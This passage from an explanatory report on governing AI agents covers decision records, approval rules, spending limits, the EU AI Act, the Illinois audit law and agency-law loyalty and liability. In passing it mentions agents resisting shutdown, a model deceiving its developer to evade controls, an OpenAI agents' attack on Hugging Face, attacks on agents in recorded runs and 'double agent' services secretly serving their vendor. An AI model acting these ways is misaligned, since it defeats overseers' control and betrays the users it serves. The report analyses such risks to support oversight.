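| Rationale | The warehouse confirms that 100 chairs arrived. The agreed price is 50 euros. The supplier should not have to wait for money that nobody disputes. |
| Confidence | Medium, because the buyer may have agreed to a higher price by phone |
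| Falsifier | If the buyer confirms that she agreed to 56 euros before the delivery, choose A. |

This is more useful to the supplier than "price does not match the order", because he knows what evidence would get him the other 600 euros. But a well-written record could still have little to do with how the agent makes decisions, so Lumbroso proposes a two-part test.

In the first part, a person or AI model not involved in the decision reads only the record and predicts what the agent would do if the facts were different. If the buyer had confirmed the higher price, the reader should predict A. If the warehouse had received no chairs, the falsifier wouldn't determine the answer, but the reader could infer from the rationale that the agent should choose C. If the supplier had only used a different page layout, the reader should still predict B.

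In the second part, a tester gives the same version of the model the original task twice without the record, once unchanged and once with the new fact. The tester then compares the model's choices with the reader's predictions.

If the agent switches from B to C when only the layout changes, the record may have left out something that affected the choice. The switch could also be random, so the tester should repeat both runs several times. If the agent still chooses B after the buyer confirms the higher price, its falsifier may be meaningless, or the agent may have had a good reason to ignore the confirmation.

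This test measures whether a reader can use the record to predict the agent's behaviour, which is a large part of what the manager needs. It avoids the difficult question of whether the record describes the computation that produced the decision. It also can't establish that the facts in the record are true, since a reader might correctly predict how the agent would respond to a forged delivery note. The test requires the company to keep the original documents and the vendor to keep the old model. Lumbroso intends it for only a sample of decisions.

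Requiring all five parts would not be enough. Lumbroso reports on an audit of ten falsifiers from everyday use of the format, all of which described the consequences of a mistake instead of what would change the decision. For the chairs, such a falsifier would be, "If this is wrong, we will owe the supplier 600 euros and an apology," which may be true but doesn't help a reader predict anything.

In one of Lumbroso's examples, a draft record for a program he maintains recommended switching off an option by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off by default since 2022, so Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation and left the mistake in the record. He presents such episodes as illustrations, not controlled evidence, and accepts that a skilled person with a capable model might have done equally well without the format. He has not run the two-part test on any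 of these examples.

### Choosing between approval, sampling and limits

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should determine how far people automate an action:

- how severe the harm would be
- whether, and how quickly, someone could undo it
- how much time there is for review
- whether anyone can verify the action independently of the model
- whether an adversary can influence the information behind it

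The paper considers reversibility the most important, because a reversible error is merely a cost. But the ability of adversaries to influence the information deserves nearly as much weight in a finance office, where criminals write some of the invoices. Together with the five conditions for replacing trust, these properties lead to different controls for different acts:

| Kind of act | Main control | Example |
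| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent, small and usually recoverable | Sampling afterwards | Ordinary payments to regular suppliers |
| Rare, serious and hard to undo, with time for review | Approval beforehand | Changing a supplier's bank account |
| Serious, but too fast or too frequent for review | Limits on authority | The amount the agent can send in one day |

Reviewers who face constant requests tend to approve them by reflex. Requiring approval for everything that nobody can exactly undo would be safer in theory, but it would give them all 1,000 payments to review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests blocking dangerous actions automatically, allowing low-risk ones and sending only the rest to a person.

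How well this works depends on the rules. Waghmare and Sufi applied several sets of rules to recordings of agents at work, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A simple rule, which required approval for actions that change something but not for those that only read data, would have paused 18 of the attacks. Another rule also required approval if an agent had read data and then tried to do anything that could send data to an unapproved destination. It would have paused all 29, including 11 that it caught only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. Across 1,209 harmless recordings, it would have raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. Since these were recordings, nobody knows whether a person would have refused the harmful requests.

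Even so, the better rule would have interrupted about a fifth of the agents' harmless actions. The manager needs far fewer approvals if she reserves them for acts that determine what the agent can do later. If the bank sends money only to accounts on an approved list, the act that needs approval is adding an account to the list. Perhaps five suppliers a day ask for this, and a clerk can phone each of them on a number the company already had. The approval can name both the supplier and the account so that the agent can't use it for any other.

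Limits have the advantage that they work even if nobody notices a problem. They also make sampling more useful. If no single payment can exceed *L*, reviewers sample a share *s* of payments and they recognise a share *r* of the harmful ones, the average loss up to the first discovery is at most

*L* / (*s* × *r*)

With a limit of 10,000 euros, a 5% sample and 80% recognition, this is 250,000 euros. Lowering the limit to 2,500 euros reduces it to 62,500 euros. The manager could get the same reduction by checking four times as many payments, but that would take another five hours a day. With the lower limit, more of the company's legitimate payments will need someone's approval. Since many small payments can add up to a large loss, the bank should also cap the daily total.

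Some decisions leave no time for approval. If the agent discovers that a criminal has taken over a supplier's email account, it may have only seconds to stop a payment. The manager could let the agent pause payments by itself but require a person to restart them. A long pause could still hurt an honest supplier, who therefore needs a way to object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each action an identifier that outsiders can use to challenge the action without access to the company's internal systems.

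In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu argues that people should set clear limits on an agent's authority and remain able to revoke it. He also worries that people who delegate too much will gradually lose the ability to supervise. That risk is another reason to keep sampling an agent's work even when it has a good record. Clerks who check 50 payments a day will know what a normal one looks like when the agent refers a strange one to them.

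These checks need not take long. Suppose that each day the clerks spend ten minutes on each of five account changes, five minutes on each of ten payments above the limit and two minutes on each of 50 sampled payments. That comes to 3 hours and 20 minutes, a tenth of the time they would need to read everything. The manager is still trusting the agent with the about 940 payments a day that nobody reads, but only within limits that the bank enforces.

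## What laws and voluntary commitments require

No law required the finance manager to set her bank limits and daily samples. Legislators have begun to require similar precautions from AI companies, mostly for uses more dangerous than paying invoices. Some rules require only records. Others require that someone able to understand a system supervise it, or that an independent party examine its developer. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 focuses on records and supervision. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American state law to require independent audits of AI developers.

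| Demand | Rule | Who it covers | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records and disclosure | EU AI Act: logs and instructions for users | Makers and users of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Records and disclosure | California and New York: published safety plans and incident reports | Developers of the most advanced models | January 2026 and January 2027 |
| Competent supervision | EU AI Act: human oversight | Makers and users of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
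| Independent examination | Illinois SB 315: annual audit | Large developers of the most advanced models | January 2028 |
| Independent examination | White House accord: external auditor | Six companies, voluntarily | Signed September 2026 |

### Logs and supervisors in the European Union

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, grades exams or helps run a power grid. These duties would apply to Walton's recruiter, who uses AI to rank applicants, but probably not to the manager's agent, because paying invoices is not listed as a high-risk use.

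The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them to record events automatically. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The developer and the organisation using the system (the "deployer") must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short for some complaints. If a job applicant first suspects discrimination eight months after being turned down, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law required it to be kept longer.

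The developer must also give deployers instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it could become dangerous. Where relevant, the instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

The rules on human oversight go further by requiring that supervisors be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The developer must also help them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The deployer must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the experiments on overreliance, people caught more mistakes when checking was easy, but the Act doesn't specify how easy checking must be. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must usually confirm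 a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The Act relies less on independent examination. Article 43, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of hiring and grading software assess their own compliance without a "notified body", an organisation that an EU country designates to assess high-risk systems. Verma and colleagues include hiring and education among the areas these bodies evaluate, but the Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed it under other laws.

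Companies don't have to meet these high-risk duties yet. The original deadline was August 2026 for uses on the Act's list and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. That was a reasonable concern, but the delay leaves job applicants without these protections for another 16 months.

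The provisions on logs and oversight all impose duties on a developer or deployer. Schneier complains that laws such as the AI Act regulate AI systems instead of the humans behind them, but that doesn't seem true of these provisions.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois regulates the companies that develop the most powerful models rather than particular uses of AI. Its Act applies to "frontier" models, which took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It requires audits only for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

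The Illinois Act takes effect in stages. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028. This is why Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the effective date as 1 January 2027, while Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives 1 January 2028.

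The framework explains how the developer will manage catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the Act specifies, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A forged invoice in the finance office would not meet this definition.

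Each year, an independent auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, and the lead auditor must sign the results.

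The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley writes that the developer must also give the report to the state, but the Illinois General Assembly requires only a redacted copy. Even if officials ask to see the report, the developer may withhold passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, which implies that officials may sometimes have one. In general, though, they will have to trust the auditor about the redacted passages.

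The audit also measures a developer mainly against its own promises, so ambitious promises carry more legal risk than modest ones. Suppose one company promises two weeks of tests for biological risks before each release and completes them. Another promises ten weeks but stops after eight. Although the second company tested four times as long, only it has broken its framework. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

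These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one at $20 billion. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Bad publicity from a published audit may deter a large developer more than the penalties do.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face probably would not have counted. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A company could have a serious warning, such as the message board that OpenAI's staff found in May, and have no duty under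 this Act to report it.

### Finding the auditors

Illinois requires audits of AI developers, but the profession that would do them barely exists. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Act sets no licence or certificate for auditors and creates no board to discipline them. It does require auditors to follow accepted auditing standards and to be competent, which includes having experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Accounting firms know how to audit a company against its own rules but would need to add expertise in frontier models. Organisations that test AI models have that expertise but don't usually certify compliance.

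Malackowski and Malackowski add that many testing organisations have research relationships with the developers, which they say the Act forbids. But the Act bars a *financial interest* between auditor and developer, so a research partnership without one could be permissible, although it might still make the auditor reluctant to criticise the developer.

Malackowski and Malackowski expect an AI assurance profession to develop, as one did for other risky products. They run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if the profession grew. In 1894, an investigator for insurers opened a laboratory in Chicago, later Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical equipment, because electrical fires were destroying buildings and a manufacturer's assurance did not prove that a product was safe. The comparison is encouraging, but nobody can test whether a model will help to cause a catastrophe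 as directly as a tester can try to set a lamp on fire.

California has begun to organise such a profession. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations". According to a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, these organisations must have appropriate expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill covered two kinds of examination: whether a system complies with state law, and whether it meets an advanced safety standard. The second could go beyond a developer's own promises.

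The other bill, AB 1405, creates a California registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An Illinois developer could choose an auditor from this registry, but the Illinois Act does not require it, so the developer could also choose one that California would have rejected.

### Promises by the laboratories

Some companies have promised outside scrutiny that no law requires. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

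An embedded evaluator could notice things that an annual auditor would learn too late, such as the warning signs that OpenAI's staff didn't connect before the attack on Hugging Face. That would help only if the evaluator could stop a test or alert someone who could. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may start to share the staff's assumptions.

Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord, described in the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

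A voluntary promise can still have some effect, because companies can act on it before a legislature passes a law, and customers and journalists can ask whether they have kept it. But a company under pressure to release a model can abandon the promise without penalty. Customers also can't learn from a signature on an accord who the auditor is, what the auditor may see, or whether the results will be made public. Until the company answers these questions, customers have reason to expect an audit but don't have the evidence it would provide.

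### Objections to compulsory audits

Companies may respond to compulsory audits by producing better paperwork instead of safer systems, as Power feared. The Illinois Act makes this tempting because a vague framework is hard to violate. The EU's rules also leave room for this. Verma and colleagues cite Pavlidis's observation that the AI Act gives no specific techniques for making a system explainable to auditors. They also report that many developers see documentation as slow and optional because they switch between several projects.

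Paperwork can still be useful if someone compares it with what happened. An auditor can check the dates and results of promised tests, interview the staff who ran them and repeat a few. The Illinois Act allows this by giving the auditor access to the necessary materials, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. It does not require auditors to repeat any tests, so whether they do will depend largely on what they come to regard as good practice. Legislators could set a minimum amount of testing, though they would have to keep revising it as models changed.

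Audits could also expose secrets. An auditor who copied a model's parameters, or a list of weaknesses in its safeguards, could do great damage by losing them. The Illinois General Assembly therefore lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. These rules protect the model but make the auditor's conclusions harder to check, because the auditor may have no copy of the evidence if another expert later disputes a finding. The developer could reduce this problem by keeping a sealed copy of everything the auditor relied on. The Act requires the developer to keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but it doesn't require the developer to keep the auditor's working papers.

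Companies have legal reasons for secrecy too. Cooley warns that an audit report may become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in a lawsuit. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. A developer might discuss its worst problems only with its lawyers. Regulators could encourage candour by reducing penalties for problems that a company reports and repairs quickly. They should be more hesitant to shield the report from people the company has harmed, who may need it to prove their case.

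Audits could also protect large companies from competition. Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. The Illinois Act spares smaller developers this expense by exempting them from the audit, but the exemption leaves some powerful models unaudited. A company with revenue of $400 million could train the same model as a larger rival and would only have to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Act, as Malackowski and Malackowski report, but their support doesn't show whether they wanted safety or an advantage over competitors. A threshold that also included a model's dangerous capabilities would cover more of the risk, but someone would first have to measure those capabilities.

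The most serious objection is that developers will pay their own auditors. Illinois forbids them to make payment depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another next year. At $2 million a year, an auditor who writes a harsh report could lose $8 million over the following four years without anyone breaking that rule. An auditor in this position couldn't earn Ghanem and Al-Bander's top mark for independence.

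The Act offers a partial safeguard by making auditors disclose their methods, their conflicts of interest and the staff involved. Other experts can then criticise a careless audit, as far as the redactions allow. It would be better if developers paid into a common fund and the state used it to hire the auditors. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it could build on that system. State officials might choose auditors badly, but they would not lose a customer when an auditor found a problem.

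### Why the usual controls may fail

Even after an excellent audit of the developer, the manager's agent would still make 1,000 judgements a day. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) approaches this problem through the law and economics of agency, which concern people who act on behalf of others, such as lawyers and company directors. The person they act for is the "principal". Agents usually know more about their own actions than their principals do, and no set of instructions can cover everything. If a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, the agent still has to decide what to sell, to whom and how.

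Principals have traditionally relied on incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that each may fail with AI agents:

- **Incentives.** A company can give its chief executive shares so that she gains when its owners do. Software doesn't by default want money, and a developer who made it want some would create a conflict of interest that had not existed before. Many of its failures also come from incompetence, which a bonus wouldn't cure.
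- **Monitoring.** Agents may act too fast, and in ways too hard to interpret, for people to follow. Kolt quotes other legal scholars on the oddity of asking humans to monitor systems "designed to improve on human performance". AI monitors could keep up, but they may have the same faults as the agents they watch.
- **Enforcement.** A fine or a prison sentence means nothing to software. A company can switch an agent off, but this may be expensive if the business depends on it, and some agents might resist.

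This argument is persuasive about punishing software, but much less so about punishing companies, which do care about money. Kolt's doubts about monitoring also apply more to tracking every action than to sampling or limiting actions, as a bank does when it caps transfers.

Kolt wants new rules to follow three principles. Inclusivity means that agents should take account of people other than their users, such as the suppliers whom an invoice agent may refuse to pay. Visibility means knowing when an AI agent is involved and what it is doing, through identifiers, live monitoring and logs. It also means giving auditors more access to the underlying models. Liability means holding developers, deployers and users responsible for harm. Visibility overlaps with auditing, but liability can also cover conduct that no auditor has examined.

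### Loyalty where instructions run out

An auditor needs a standard to judge an agent by, but an agent can follow every written rule and still act against its user's interests. Suppose a manager lets her agent decide how to finance early payments to suppliers. It sends 2 million euros a month through a lender that charges 0.5% more than the company's bank, costing the company an extra 10,000 euros a month, because the lender pays the agent's vendor a commission. Every supplier receives the right amount on time, so an auditor who compares payments with invoices will find nothing wrong.

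Schneier calls services like this "double agents" because they seem to work for the customer while also secretly working for their owners. Agency law imposes a duty of loyalty on human agents. Kolt explains that an agent must not profit from transactions made for the principal, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse the principal's property and confidential information. The manager then doesn't have to foresee the commission and prohibit it, because the duty sets a standard for the choices her instructions left open.

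Kolt considers several ways to apply this to AI. The law could require an agent to disclose possible conflicts of interest and keep the user's information confidential. It could also presume disloyalty until someone explained how the agent's action served the user. In the finance office, the vendor would then have to show that the expensive lender was a good choice for the manager's company, perhaps because it paid suppliers faster, and the manager would not have to prove why the agent chose it.

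Current agency law recognises only people and organisations as agents, so software can't owe a legal duty under it. Kolt doesn't claim that this law applies directly to AI. Legislators would have to impose the duty on the vendor or developer. One practical advantage is that a judge can find out who received a commission without working out how to translate loyalty into a machine's behaviour, which Kolt says is, on some level, the whole problem of AI alignment.

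Loyalty to the user may conflict with Kolt's principle of inclusivity. An agent that served only the manager's company would pay small suppliers as late as the contract allowed. Kolt rejects "single-minded loyalty" for this reason, but leaves open whose interests should prevail. If the company has promised to pay within ten days, the agent can follow that promise, but otherwise a duty of loyalty won't protect the suppliers, and they need rights of their own, such as a legal limit on late payment.

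Someone also has to discover the disloyalty. The commission may appear only in the vendor's accounts, which the agent's log doesn't cover. An employee may be the first to notice it. Illinois protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers or violations of its Act, but a clerk who reported a hidden commission would need protection from some other law.

### Who pays for the harm

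Liability gives companies a reason to take care even when nobody is watching. Suppose a vendor could spend 200,000 euros on a safeguard that would spare its customers 500,000 euros in losses. The vendor saves money by skipping the safeguard if it doesn't have to compensate them. Liability makes the safeguard worth buying when customers would otherwise recover more than 40% of their losses. If they could prove only a quarter of their claims, the vendor would expect to pay 125,000 euros and might still skip the safeguard.

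Good records make liability more effective. A customer who loses money has a strong reason to examine the log, even if nobody reads it day to day.

It is harder to decide who should pay when a developer, a vendor and a user have all contributed to the harm. Traditional agency law often makes a principal's liability depend on its control over the agent. Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's warning that this would reward companies for controlling their AI agents less. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. This approach would favour making the developer or vendor pay if the underlying model accepts a forged invoice as genuine, but the manager's company if she had raised the daily limit to 1 million euros and ignored a warning.

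Agency law also holds principals responsible for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI would cover decisions that a company made long before the harmful payment. The existing rule usually covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. Without the limit, victims would be compensated more often, but a careful developer might have to pay for an accident that nobody could have anticipated. Legislators could keep the limit and still treat a general type of accident as foreseeable, such as an agent accepting a new kind of forgery.

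Stricter liability can have unwanted effects too. The law expects more care from specialists, so an agent built for accounting might have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose one. Kolt fears that wealthy developers would then avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources. Setting the standard by task could avoid this, since any agent sold for paying invoices would have to meet the same standard.

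The Illinois Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights intact. Victims can still recover only what the defendant can pay. If the vendor has 50,000 euros and its agent loses 500,000 of the company's money, the company will recover at most a tenth of it, even with a perfect log and a favorable ruling. The manager should ask for proof that the vendor has insurance before she signs the contract.
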